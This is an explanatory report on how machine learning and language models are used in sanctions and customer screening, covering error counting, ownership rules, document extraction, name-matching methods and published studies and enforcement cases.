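# AI in sanctions and customer screening: how reliable it is and how it fails

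## What screening is and how its errors are counted

Sanctions screening means checking customers, payments and trading partners against official lists of people, companies and ships with which the law prohibits or restricts dealings. Banks and payment firms do most of it. Exporters do a version of it when they try to establish who will really receive their goods. There is far too much to check by hand, so for decades software has compared the names and people have reviewed the matches it flagged. Software now uses machine learning for some of the comparison, and some firms have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for part of the review.

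### The lists and the legal duty

Four issuers of sanctions lists matter most to an international bank: the UN Security Council, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the European Union and the United Kingdom. Their lists overlap but are not identical. Huyut (2026) built a test of screening tools for *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* by downloading the British and EU lists on 4 November 2026 and keeping every person with a recorded date of birth and a name in Latin letters. This left 7,103 entries for 5,296 people, because many people appear on both lists. An entry can hold several aliases and dates of birth, and about seven in ten of the entries also gave the name in another script.

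A bank that finds it is dealing with a listed party generally must freeze the assets it holds for that party. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to apply such sanctions "without delay". Turkish law, which governs Huyut's bank, uses the same phrase.

To freeze the right person's money, a bank has to know who its customers are. KYC (know your customer) is the legal duty to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what risk it poses. For a person, this means collecting identity details and verifying them against a document. For a company, it also means tracing the owners, because sanctions on a person can extend to companies that are not on any list. How much a bank must collect is still partly in dispute. The EU is drafting detailed rules under its new anti-money-laundering regulation, and the banks'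 lobby, EBF (2026), asked in May for a "pragmatic approach" to place of birth and multiple nationalities. These details often distinguish an innocent customer from a listed person with the same name.

The same EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, also limits automation. According to Huyut, a bank may rely on an AI system to decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer only with "meaningful human intervention", and the customer can demand an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

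Banks screen both customers and payments. A bank checks a customer who applies for an account, and checks again when the lists or the customer's details change. It has a file to draw on, and an applicant can usually wait a day. A payment message contains much less information, typically names, account numbers and perhaps an address, and one of the two parties is often another bank's customer. The payer may expect the money to arrive in seconds. The time available largely determines which tools suit each kind of screening. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff study, Allen and Hatfield (2025) found language models more than 10,000 times slower at comparing names than fuzzy matching, which scores names by how similar their letters or words are. They expect payment screening to use language models only for doubtful cases, while account opening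 can use them more freely.

### One customer, from file to decision

In an invented example, a customer named Yusuf Karaman, born on 3 May 1980, applies for an account. A sanctions list has an entry for a Yousef Karaman, born on 5 March 1980.

The bank first builds the customer's file from the application and an identity document. It can use AI to read the documents or to check that the face on a video call matches the passport photo. The EU's banking authority, the EBA (2025), counts remote identification of new customers among the uses of AI in the sector. If the software misreads the birth year at this stage, every later comparison uses the wrong one.

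The next step, the candidate search, quickly picks which list entries to compare with the customer. A bank with a million customers and a list of 7,000 entries has seven billion possible pairs, too many for slow methods. The search relies mainly on fuzzy matching, but it can also use embeddings. A model turns each name into a long row of numbers, giving similar rows to names it treats as alike, and the search returns the list entries whose rows are closest to the customer's. Huyut's test system used both methods, and its embeddings also covered names in their original scripts.

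The system then scores how similar the two names are. Turning "Yusuf Karaman" into "Yousef Karaman" takes two edits, one added letter and one changed letter. The longer name has fourteen characters including the space, so a simple edit-based score is 1 − 2/14, or about 86 out of 100. The bank has chosen a matching threshold, and two names that score above it count as a possible match. Huyut used a threshold of 85, on a somewhat different fuzzy measure. If the bank uses 85 here, Karaman's application raises an alert. A bank could also use a language model to produce the score, an approach Allen and Hatfield tested.

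Trained classifiers usually come next. Engineers train one on past alerts and staff decisions about them, and the classifier combines the name score with dates, countries and other fields to estimate how likely the match is to be real. The bank can use that estimate to sort the queue or to close the least likely alerts. Huyut cites earlier work in which machine learning of this kind, applied to alerts from a rule-based money-laundering system, removed many false alerts and kept most of the true ones.

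In level-1 review, a reviewer compares the customer's record with the list entry and either clears the alert or escalates it. Huyut's 291-word written policy allows the reviewer to clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer is someone else. A date of birth that conflicts with every date on the entry is enough, as is a name that is actually different and not another spelling, but a difference in nationality alone is not. The policy treats a swapped day and month as a minor discrepancy, not a conflict. Karaman's alert involves such a swap, 3 May against 5 March, so the reviewer escalates it. If the entry had given 1962 as the year of birth, the reviewer could have cleared the alert quickly.

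The appeal of language models is clearest at this step because the work is repetitive and some of the evidence is text. The model receives the policy, the customer's record and the list entry, and returns a decision with a reason. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening*, from the maintainers of an open database of sanctions targets, also places the models after name matching, where they can use biographies and notes that a name matcher cannot.

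A senior investigator now asks for Karaman's place of birth, his passport number and perhaps a photograph of the listed man. If these show that Karaman is not the listed man, the bank opens his account some days late. If they confirm that he is, the bank freezes any assets it holds for him and reports to the authorities.

### How widely firms use these tools

The large surveys do not report sanctions screening separately, so the best available figures cover broader categories. The closest fit is *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF, 2026), which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those that answered the question, 52% used AI for KYC and the prevention of money laundering, but only 24% had fully deployed it, while the other 28% were still piloting or developing it. These figures probably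 overstate adoption, because firms reported their own use and those keen on AI are more likely to take part in a voluntary survey about it.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, covers AI of every kind. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms used some AI, up from 75% in 2024, though the regulators warn that the samples differ. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, about 80% had deployed AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks over several steps, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% had or planned agents for sensitive acts such as initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. Clearing a sanctions alert is roughly comparable to these acts.

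The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) describes a similar gap between having AI tools and controlling them. It lists name screening among the early uses of AI and reports that over half of institutions have AI somewhere in their risk functions, but fewer than a third have a fully integrated way of governing the models. OpenSanctions reported in May 2026 that most compliance teams were still deciding whether they wanted language models at all. Machine learning in some form is therefore now common in compliance work, but language models that make the final decision on an alert appear to be rare.

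### Two errors with unequal costs

A screening system can make two kinds of error, which the law treats very differently. It can miss a listed party, either by never flagging it or by wrongly clearing the alert, or it can raise a false alert about someone who is not the listed party.

A missed match can let a listed party move money, which sanctions exist to prevent, and under US civil law it can be a breach even if nobody intended it. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that OFAC can impose civil penalties on a person who neither knew nor had reason to know of the violation, whereas criminal cases typically require wilful or knowing conduct. A bank that screened in good faith but missed a listed customer because of an unusual spelling can therefore still be penalised. The maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation in January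 2025, according to the National Law Review. OFAC may reduce the penalty if the bank has an effective compliance programme, but the missed match still counts as a breach.

A false alert first harms a person who has done nothing wrong. It can delay a salary, stall a house purchase, or lead an applicant to give up on the bank. Bank staff also spend time reviewing it. Each case is small, but there are a great many of them. In the extreme, a bank may decide that a whole class of customers is more trouble than it is worth and stop serving all of them. This practice is called de-risking, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) hopes better models will make it unnecessary.

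Because of this imbalance, banks tend to flag too much. Allen and Hatfield describe fuzzy matching as a method that accepts false alerts to avoid missed matches. In Huyut's test, the program likewise escalated the customer when it could not read a model's answer.

### Counting the errors in a million customers

Two ratios describe how well a screen works. Recall is the share of true matches that the system finds, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true matches. The two can differ widely when true matches are rare.

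A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 10 are on a sanctions list. Its screen finds 95% of the listed customers (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of everybody else. On average, it finds 9.5 of the 10 and raises about 20,000 false alerts. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real matches, is 9.5 divided by roughly 20,010, which is just under 0.05%, or about one in 2,100. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 3,300 hours.

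The screen's low precision in this example comes almost entirely from the rarity of listed customers. On a test set in which half the records are true matches, the same screen would have a precision of 98%. Allen and Hatfield's test pairs have this half-and-half mix, which is sensible for comparing methods, but precision measured on them cannot be applied to a bank. For half of this bank's alerts to be real, the screen would have to wrongly flag fewer than ten of the million customers. Plain accuracy, the share of all customers sorted correctly, is misleading here because it ranks a broken screen that never flags anyone (99.999%) above this one (98.0%).

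In this example, a model then reviews the alerts. It clears 98% of the false ones but also wrongly clears 2% of the true ones.

| | Listed customers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| In the bank | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the screen | 9.5 | about 20,000 |
| Still flagged after the model's review | 9.31 | about 400 |

Staff now have about 410 alerts to read instead of 20,000, and one in 44 is a true match. But recall falls from 95% to 93.1%, because the model's misses add to the screen's. The bank now misses 0.69 listed customers on average, up from 0.5.

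Suppose instead that the bank had bought a much worse model that also clears 98% of the false alerts but discards half of the true ones. Recall for the whole system would fall to 47.5%, and staff would have about 405 alerts left to review. The two models would be nearly impossible to tell apart in a monthly report, because both cut the alerts by 98% and the worse one leaves slightly less work.

A reported fall in false alerts is therefore weak evidence of safety. When someone opens a false alert, finds a conflicting birth date and closes it, the system logs each step, so the bank can count all its false alerts. A missed match creates no such record, and the account looks like any other. The bank in the example does not know that it has ten listed customers, so it cannot calculate its recall, which has that number as its denominator. It may learn of a miss when an investigator calls or another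 bank catches the same person, or it may never find out.

Rereading a sample of cleared alerts is unlikely to reveal a wrongly cleared one. The better model clears about 19,600 alerts, of which on average 0.19 belong to a listed customer, so a team that rereads 1,000 at random has roughly a 1% chance of finding an error. This check also misses listed customers who never triggered an alert, and they may be the larger group. Huyut tested the system with 1,200 fictitious listed customers, many under altered spellings. The fuzzy search raised no alert on the right entry for 83 of them, while the three language models that reviewed the alerts each wrongly cleared between 17 and 25.

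The HKMA wants banks to show their boards measurable outcomes from AI, such as fewer false positives, more efficient investigation and better detection. A bank can measure the first two from its own logs. To measure detection, it needs cases whose correct answer it already knows, and real ones are so scarce that it has to make them up. Huyut could count 83 misses only by using such made-up cases. Recall measured this way covers the kinds of names and disguises that the testers thought to include.

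## Building the customer's file: documents, owners and press reports

Screening software compares the customer's file with the lists, so it cannot find a listed person whose name the bank never recorded. For a private customer such as Karaman, building the file mostly means correctly copying the names, date and place of birth, nationality and document number from an identity document. A company's file takes more work because the bank needs its registered name and number, its directors, the people who may sign for it and the people who own it, often through several layers of other companies. A listed person who wants to avoid detection is most likely to be in one of those layers.

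No single check covers all of this. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on vetting merchants, sorts the usual checks by what each can establish. Verifying an applicant's identity links them to genuine evidence of who they are, but it does not give the bank a full list of the company's owners or prove that the applicant may sign for the company. Someone who can log in to the company's bank account is not necessarily its owner. The rules on evidence are still changing. In September 2026 US regulators confirmed that banks may accept mobile driver's licences and similar digital credentials as identity documents.

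### Reading the documents

Much of the evidence about a company arrives as scans of annual reports and shareholder registers, which can run to dozens of pages with only a few relevant lines. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) describes how the Singaporean bank OCBC handles them. The software splits each document into pages and turns the images into text. It ranks the pages by how relevant they look to the fields the bank wants and drops most of the lower-ranked ones. A small vision-language model then reads the text and layout of the remaining pages together and fills in the fields. Staff can review the result.

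Ranking pages first and passing only the top ones to the model saves money, because the model is the expensive part, but the ranking can also fail. If the page that names a 30% shareholder ranks too low, the model doesn't receive it and returns a list of owners that omits the shareholder but looks just as complete.

*LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the Canadian bank BMO for documents such as payroll and tax records. The pipeline uses a model to extract values, then checks them with explicit rules and arithmetic. For a shareholder register, such a check could test whether the holdings add up to 100%. That would catch a 50% stake misread as 5%, but not a swap of two owners' stakes, because the total would stay the same.

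Outsiders can verify little about how well banks' own pipelines work. Spectra (2026), by Miray Wahib and colleagues, is a rules-driven language model pipeline built for KYC documents. Its data are proprietary, as Huyut notes, so outsiders cannot rerun its tests, and another bank cannot tell whether its results would hold for a different mix of documents.

*FIRME* (2026) measures error rates on a related task, extracting relationships between companies from material for investors. It counts a relationship as hallucinated if the passage the model quotes as evidence is not in the source, or if the other company cannot be traced to the source. On investor calls, the hallucination rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.6% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Newer models probably do better. The rate at which systems attached an extracted name to the wrong company varied much more. For Opus, it was 3.2%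 on the calls. In another comparison, FIRME's own method with GPT-5.4-mini had about half the hallucination rate of a standard alternative (5.9% against 11.5%) but attached more names to the wrong company (22% against 17%).

A bank can copy the quotation check cheaply. The model must quote the sentence that supports each fact, and ordinary software then searches the document for those exact words. This catches invented evidence, but not a genuine sentence about one company called Meridian Holdings that ends up in the file of another company with the same name.

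Agents that search the web can make a cruder version of the same mistake. *Attribute or Abstain* (2026) tested tools for looking up African businesses and included 24 companies that did not exist. For five of them, an agent reported other, real companies. For the fictitious Benue Crestline Agro Industries Ltd, it returned 17 firms, most of them in consulting, outsourcing or company registration. Asked whether the company was registered in Nigeria, it had apparently searched for firms that provide registration services. The agent vetted each firm it found, but no step checked that the firm was the one in the question. The simpler systems in the test never stated a value for a fictitious company. Six other errors came from mistaking the location of a factory, shop or job posting, or a place in the company's name, for the company's city.

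### Which owners count

Under its 50 percent rule, OFAC treats an unlisted company as blocked if one or more blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. Blocking freezes the company's property and bars Americans from dealing with it. JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* explains that this happens automatically, without a separate listing.

When a listed person's stake makes a company blocked, the whole of that company's stake in any other company counts. Suppose a listed person owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B. A is blocked, so its full 50% stake counts and B is blocked too, even though multiplying the shares, as most people would at first, gives the person only a 25% interest in B. In a chain of five companies with a 50% stake at every link, the person's economic interest in the last one is about 3%, and it is also blocked. If the person owns only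 49% of A, neither company is blocked, even if A owns all of B.

To apply the rule, a program can start with the set of listed persons. For each company, it totals the shares that members of the set hold directly and adds the company to the set if the total reaches 50%. It repeats this until a full pass adds no new company.

The US rule counts ownership alone. A listed person who merely manages a company does not make it blocked, although OFAC warns that Americans may not enter into a contract that the listed person signs on its behalf. (US export controls treat ownership under separate rules.)

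The UK test covers control as well as ownership. The High Court's *Tonzip Maritime Ltd v 2Rivers Pte Ltd* (2025) quotes it from the regulations on Belarus. A company needs to meet only one of two conditions. The first is that the sanctioned person holds more than 50% of the shares or votes, or can appoint or remove most of the board. The second is that it is reasonable to expect that the person could, if they chose, have the company run as they wish, "by whatever means", in most cases or in significant respects.

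English judges have disagreed somewhat about when a sanctioned person controls a company. The Court of Appeal once endorsed the view that the control condition is met when the person "calls the shots", whether or not they own a stake in the company. The High Court later limited the condition to influence that already exists, because otherwise President Putin would arguably control companies he had never heard of.

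EU sanctions law does not define control, according to the High Court. The court quoted EU guidance from 2018, which the Council has since updated. Under the 2018 guidance, paying a company that a listed person owns or controls counts in principle as paying that person, unless the payer shows, on the facts of the case, that the listed person will not use or benefit from the money. The US rule is automatic and does not allow this exception.

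The table applies the US rule and the UK share condition to four structures in which X and Y are listed persons.

| Structure | Listed persons' interest in B, by multiplying | US rule | UK share condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A, A owns 50% of B | 25% | A and B blocked | Not met: 50% is not more than 50% |
| X owns 49% of A, A owns 100% of B | 49% | Neither blocked | Not met |
| X and Y each own 30% of B | 60% | B blocked | Met only if X and Y have a joint arrangement |
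| X owns 60% of A, A owns 30% of B | 18% | Only A blocked | Met for A only |

Once the shares are known, most of this is arithmetic, and there is no good reason to use a language model for it. The joint arrangement in the third row needs some judgment, because under UK law it can be an understanding that nobody could enforce in court. Where the share condition isn't met, the control condition still applies, and testing it is nearly all judgment. Investigators have to ask who appoints the managers, or whether a sale to a relative was genuine. A model can collect the evidence and put it in date order, but a person should weigh the evidence.

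### Finding the owners

The arithmetic is only useful if the bank knows who the owners are. Comparing company names finds some related companies but misses others. Gupta (2026) tested this in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, using 6.6 million US federal contract records in which suppliers report their own ultimate parent company. The benchmark has 13,716 true pairs of a company and its parent, and three false pairs for each true one. In 55% of the true pairs, the names are identical apart from case, punctuation and spacing. Another 21.5% share a distinctive word, and the remaining 23.5% share none, as with Blue Aerospace LLC and its parent, HEICO Corp.

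The strongest of five matching methods found all the pairs of identical names, 49.9% of the pairs that shared a word and 4.2% of those that did not. Better matching would hardly raise the last figure, because most pairs with no shared word never reached the matcher. Gupta tried seven methods of candidate search, including ones based on sound, embeddings and details other than the name. Combined, they proposed only 6.8% of these pairs. Searches for shared words were bound to miss them, but each of the other methods proposed less than 3% on its own.

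Most of the pairs with such different names are probably real links, not mistakes in the data. Gupta checked them against the lists of subsidiaries that companies file with the US securities regulator, and 64.2% of the pairs appeared there. When Gupta shuffled the parents at random, the figure was 0.16%. Gupta released the benchmark and the code, so anyone can repeat the test.

An early version of the benchmark shows why vendors' figures need caution. A trained model scored a remarkably high 88 out of 100 on the hardest pairs, but it had learned nothing about ownership. It was using addresses to tell true pairs from false ones, because parent companies usually had no address in the data, whereas the false pairs at that stage were made up of subsidiaries, which did.

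The bank therefore has to find the owner in a register or a document, and registers are often out of date. Gupta compared two official views of the same US supplier registration. Both views listed a parent other than the company itself for 248 companies, and for 18.5% of these the two parents were substantively different. Some companies had changed hands between the two snapshots, some registrations lagged behind a completed takeover, and some entries were wrong. In one of the views, almost a quarter of subsidiaries had more than one parent, because old owners had not been removed when new ones were added.

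Missing owners were more common than conflicting ones. A further 264 companies had a parent in one view and none in the other. About half of the companies with a parent in at least one view would therefore have looked independent to someone who checked only the wrong view. The register's conventions make this worse, because a supplier with no parent enters itself as its parent, as 86% of those that filled in the field did. A supplier that neglected to declare its real parent could presumably make the same entry.

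A customer file should therefore distinguish between "we checked and found no such owner" and "we do not know". An empty field can mean either, but software usually treats it as the first. The bank's cut-offs can also hide owners. Money-laundering rules commonly require a bank to identify people who own 25% or more of a company. If three listed persons own 20% each, their combined 60% makes the company blocked under the US rule. A file built to the 25% standard would contain none of their names.

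### Searching the press

Press reports can reveal what registers leave out, such as a criminal investigation or a disguised sale of shares. Keyword searches return many irrelevant results, so the task is well suited to a language model. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that searches Google for the customer's name, takes the top ten results and picks out the relevant passages. A model then scores each page from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to describe a person of that name, how negative the description is, and how risky the reported activity is. A final step combines the evidence into one risk score with a short explanation.

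Chernakov and colleagues tried three models on four groups of people. Those under US sanctions had mean scores between 0.73 and 0.86, depending on the model. Prominent computer scientists, used as the innocent group, averaged 0.03 or less. Politicians and other holders of public office averaged 0.06 to 0.09, and people on financial regulators' watchlists averaged 0.17 to 0.18. The code is open source and the names come from public databases, so outsiders can repeat much of the work.

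The system separates the extremes impressively, but mean scores are not error rates. A mean of 0.03 could come from a hundred people who each score 0.03, or from 97 who score zero and three whom the system rates as certain criminals. The paper's curves show the computer scientists bunched near zero, which is reassuring, but the watchlist result is less so. Regulators have fined, banned or warned about the people in that group, though some of the cases may be minor. Their mean score is 0.18, so at most 36% of them can have scored above 0.5, and a bank that set its cut-off there would pass most of them.

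The extreme cases were also fairly easy, because a search for a famous researcher mostly returns pages about that researcher, and a search for a sanctioned person probably returns news of the sanctions. An ordinary customer who shares a name with a criminal is harder. The agent's standard identity question is only whether the page describes "a person named" Yusuf Karaman. If a newspaper reports the fraud conviction of another Yusuf Karaman, the correct answer is yes, and the conviction counts towards the customer's score.

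The search can include a date of birth, and a bank can configure the questions, so it could also require the age, town or occupation to match. But news reports often omit these details. If the bank discards every report it cannot tie to the customer, it will discard some that are about him. It seems better to keep the uncertain reports, marked as unresolved and with links attached, and leave them out of the score until someone has reviewed them.

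### A screening report in court

In the High Court ruling already quoted and the Court of Appeal's *Tonzip Maritime Ltd v 2Rivers Pte Ltd* (2026), English judges examined a decision that rested on a screening report. The case involved World-Check, a commercial database that many banks and shipowners use, rather than a language model.

In November 2021 the owners of the tanker *Catalan Sea*, who had agreed to carry a cargo of Russian oil, learned that the shipper was Neftisa. This oil company was linked to Mikhail Gutseriev, whom the EU and UK had sanctioned that summer over his ties to the government of Belarus. The owners checked both names in World-Check. Its report on Neftisa listed Gutseriev as indirect owner and chairman until July 2021, but its report on Gutseriev listed him as Neftisa's chairman with no end date. Both reports linked to an article in which the newspaper *Kommersant*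 reported that he had transferred his controlling interest to his brother and stepped down as chairman. The owners did not open the link. They refused to load the oil, the charterers cancelled, and the owners sued for about $1 million.

The contract let the owners refuse any order that, in their reasonable judgment, would "expose" them to sanctions. In July 2025 the High Court ruled against them. The judge found nothing in the World-Check reports to show that Gutseriev still controlled Neftisa in November 2021, and thought the owners were speculating. He also gave weight to a letter from Neftisa and opinions from two law firms, all of which supported the opposite conclusion.

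On 22 May 2026 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the lower court's decision. The contract required only a reasonable judgment that there was a real risk of sanctions, but the lower court had in effect asked whether the owners could reasonably conclude that Gutseriev was in control. The owners could rely on the World-Check reports as evidence when judging that risk. The court held that, as a matter of common sense, a sanctioned man's transfer of a large stake to a relative might be cosmetic. The law firms had assumed the facts in dispute, based on information from Neftisa itself. Reading the *Kommersant* article would not have changed the answer, because the lawyers it quoted also doubted whether the authorities would accept the transfer.

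The ruling gives some support to firms that refuse business because of a screening report, at least where their contract has a similar clause. The court expressly left open what enquiries such a clause requires, and the charterers did not argue that the owners should have looked further. The case is of little help to a firm that wants to accept a customer, since a real risk of sanctions would not justify doing so.

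The two World-Check reports also show how easily a summary can omit important details. A model that condensed them to "owner and chairman: Mikhail Gutseriev" would drop the end date and the link to the article, and the dispute was largely about what happened after that date. The file should keep each fact's source and date, and record whether anyone has opened the source.

### How an error passes through the later steps

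Suppose a company called Norvik Trading applies for a bank account. Its shareholder register lists Halden Holdings with 50%, the founder with 30% and a staff trust with 20%. A listed person owns half of Halden, so both Halden and Norvik are blocked under the US rule. The model that reads the scan swaps the first and last figures, giving Halden 20%. The total is still 100%, so the arithmetic check passes. Because 20% is below the bank's 25% cut-off, nobody looks into who owns Halden, and the listed person's name never enters the file.

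The candidate search then looks up Norvik, its founder and its directors, and correctly finds none of them on a list. Every step after the first has worked as designed, but no alert is raised, so a classifier, language model or reviewer has nothing to examine.

A misread date can lead a reviewer to clear a correct alert. Suppose Karaman really is the listed man and his passport and the list entry both give his date of birth as 3 May 1980, but the software reads the year on the passport as 1960. His name still raises an alert, but the reviewer sees a twenty-year gap between the dates of birth and clears the alert, as the policy allows. Anyone who checks that decision against the file will agree with it, and will find the mistake only by going back to the passport.

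Small error rates add up along a chain of owners. If the bank identifies each link correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets a chain of three links right about 86% of the time. In the earlier example, the screen and model together found 93.1% of the listed customers. They would find about 80% of listed owners at the end of such a chain.

Tests of screening systems often start too late to catch mistakes in reading documents or tracing owners. Huyut's fictitious customers were all individuals and entered the system as finished records, so the test could not measure either kind of mistake. To measure them, a bank has to plant its test cases earlier. For example, it could feed in a scanned register with an owner known to be on a sanctions list two companies up the ownership chain, and check whether that name reaches the file. Forged documents and faces need separate tests,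 because this one covers only honest paperwork.

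## Scoring whether two names match

Screening software measures how close a customer's name is to the names on a sanctions list. Fuzzy methods do this without taking the names' meaning into account. Language models use that meaning to some extent, and they did much better than fuzzy methods in the Federal Reserve study. But the study left out most of the kinds of names that are common on sanctions lists.

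### Counting edits

The usual measure in sanctions screening, according to Kim and Yang (2024), in *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening*, is the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one name into the other. A program finds it by filling in a grid, in which d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one name and the first j characters of the other. If either beginning is empty, the distance is the length of the other one. Every other cell is the smallest of three numbers:

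d(i, j) = min { d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

Here c is 0 if the two latest characters are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options stand for deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The last cell gives the distance between the full names. Because one edit matters more in a short name, the software then adjusts for length:

similarity = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer name

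Allen and Hatfield pair NPC International, a name in their data, with another spelling of the same firm, "N.P.C. Int'l", and with a different firm, "NVC International". The different firm's name is one edit away in 17 characters, so it scores 94%. The other spelling is 12 edits away, three to add the full stops and nine to shorten "International", so it scores 29%. At any threshold from 30% to 94%, the software flags the wrong firm and misses the right one.

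Scores from different tools are not interchangeable. The basic ratio in RapidFuzz, the free software library that Huyut used, allows only insertions and deletions, so a replaced letter counts as two edits. It also divides the number of edits by the combined length of both names. For Yusuf Karaman and Yousef Karaman this gives 1 − 3/27, or 89, instead of the earlier 86. A bank with a threshold of 88 would therefore raise an alert only if it used the RapidFuzz score.

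### Comparing positions, sounds and words

Jaro-Winkler similarity is more forgiving of missing letters. Two characters match if they are the same and lie close enough together, which for a 17-character name means within seven places. Let m be the number of matching characters, t half the number of those that come in a different order, and a and b the lengths of the names. Then:

J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) ÷ 3

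Jaro-Winkler = J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J)

The second line adds a bonus for names that start alike, where p is the number of identical opening characters, up to four. Eight characters in "N.P.C. Int'l" match NPC International, all in order, so J is 0.71, and the bonus for the first letter raises the score to 0.74. NVC International scores 0.96. The gap has shrunk from 65 points to 22, but the wrong firm still scores higher. The bonus also raises the scores of unrelated people whose names start alike, such as people with one of the many Arabic first names that begin with "Abd".

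OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, the agency's free public search page, combined Jaro-Winkler with Soundex, which compares names by sound. Soundex keeps the first letter, ignores vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, using the same digit for similar consonants. Yusuf and Yousef both become Y210. Kadhafi becomes K310 and Gaddafi becomes G310, and these codes differ only because Soundex keeps the first letter.

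Edit distance handles word order badly. Turning "Karaman Yusuf" into "Yusuf Karaman" takes 12 edits in 13 characters, for a score of 8 out of 100. Token methods avoid this by splitting names into words, or tokens. Token sort puts the words in alphabetical order before comparing them, so these two names score 100. Token set finds the words the names share, compares those words with each full name and the two full names with each other, and keeps the best score. The score is 100 whenever one name contains every word of the other.

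That helps match a listed man whose middle name the bank never recorded, but a list entry with the one-word alias "Yusuf" would also score 100 against every customer called Yusuf.

A rule that requires every search word to match can miss a listed company. In July 2014 a subsidiary of the defence group Cobham screened a Russian buyer, Almaz Antey Telecommunications, two weeks after OFAC listed its majority owner, Almaz-Antey. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 27, 2018* (2018), Cobham had set the search to "fuzzy", but the software still returned only entries that contained every search word. The owner's entry did not contain "telecom", so the software raised no alert and the subsidiary shipped goods worth $745,322. Cobham paid $87,507 to settle the case, which also covered two small shipments of samples. A token-set comparison of "Almaz Antey Telecom" with "Almaz Antey"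 would have scored 100.

### What cleaning repairs

Many of these problems shrink if the bank cleans the names first. Allen and Hatfield's routine converts the text to lower case, removes punctuation, splits it into words and expands common abbreviations, with 17 replacements for company names and 37 for addresses. The table shows the edit formula's results for their three sample sets of company names, before and after this routine.

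| Original name | Compared with | Same firm? | As written | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPC International | N.P.C. Int'l | Yes | 29 | 100 |
| NPC International | NVC International | No | 94 | 94 |
| Havin Bank Limited | Havin Bank Ltd | Yes | 78 | 100 |
| Havin Bank Limited | Haven Banking Co. | No | 50 | 52 |
| Mellat Insurance Company | Mellat Ins. Co. | Yes | 54 | 75 |
| Mellat Insurance Company | Mellot Insurance Corp. | No | 79 | 71 |

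Cleaning fully fixes the scores in the first and third rows. The score for "Mellat Ins. Co." improves but stays below the usual thresholds, because the 17 replacements include "co" but not "ins". An engineer can easily add "ins", but only if someone notices it is missing. No replacement list can lower the score of 94 for NVC International, because the names differ by only one letter.

Failing to standardise capitalisation and punctuation before comparing names can be expensive. In February 2015 OFAC listed SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company that sold apps through Apple. Apple screened its developers the same day and missed the company. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple blamed a tool that failed to match "SIS DOO" in its own records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. Converting both names to lower case and removing the full stops would have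 made them identical. The address in Apple's records also matched the list. Apple did not identify the company for two years and later agreed to pay $466,912.

Cleaning can also create errors. Allen and Hatfield point out that "St." can mean "street" or "saint". Expanding legal forms can make different names look more alike. "Alfa LLC" and "Beta LLC" score about 63 as written, but the study's routine turns LLC into "limited liability company", and the long shared ending raises the score to 90. Comparing the legal form separately is probably better, but the form itself can contain a typing error. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* warns that its company matching copes poorly with spellings such as "Lymited".

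### The Federal Reserve study

Allen and Hatfield asked whether language models could do better than these methods. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists as of March 2025. They paired each with an exact copy, a close variant of the same name or address, a similar but different one, and an unrelated one, which made 2,756 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the close variants and the similar but different versions in batches of about 25, and the researchers reviewed them.

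They then tested eight other models, a larger and a smaller one from each of the Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova families. They gave each model a description of the task and a few examples, and asked it to rate its confidence that the two strings matched as a whole number from 0 to 100. Leaving out the examples, or adding worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, made little difference.

The strongest fuzzy matching method tested was RapidFuzz's weighted ratio, which chooses among several fuzzy scores according to the relative lengths of the names. The researchers applied it to cleaned text. On average over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models raised 92% fewer false alerts than this method and found 11% more true matches. The smaller models found as many true matches as the weighted ratio and raised 80% fewer false alerts.

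The second figure depends heavily on which method the models are compared with. The models found 40% more true matches than the average of four basic fuzzy methods on uncleaned text. Cleaning alone cut that lead to about 17%. More than half of the models' apparent advantage in detection therefore came from recurring abbreviations that a short replacement list can handle. Their advantage in false alerts hardly changed.

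Even so, 11% is a substantial gain. No model can find more than 100% of the true matches, so the weighted ratio must have missed at least about a tenth of them. Half of the true matches were exact copies, which every method finds, so it must have missed at least about a fifth of the altered ones.

But the larger models were much slower than the fuzzy methods, taking an average of three minutes to compare 400 pairs instead of seven thousandths of a second. All eight models are well over a year old, and current ones are probably more accurate.

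### Why the headline does not cover most listed names

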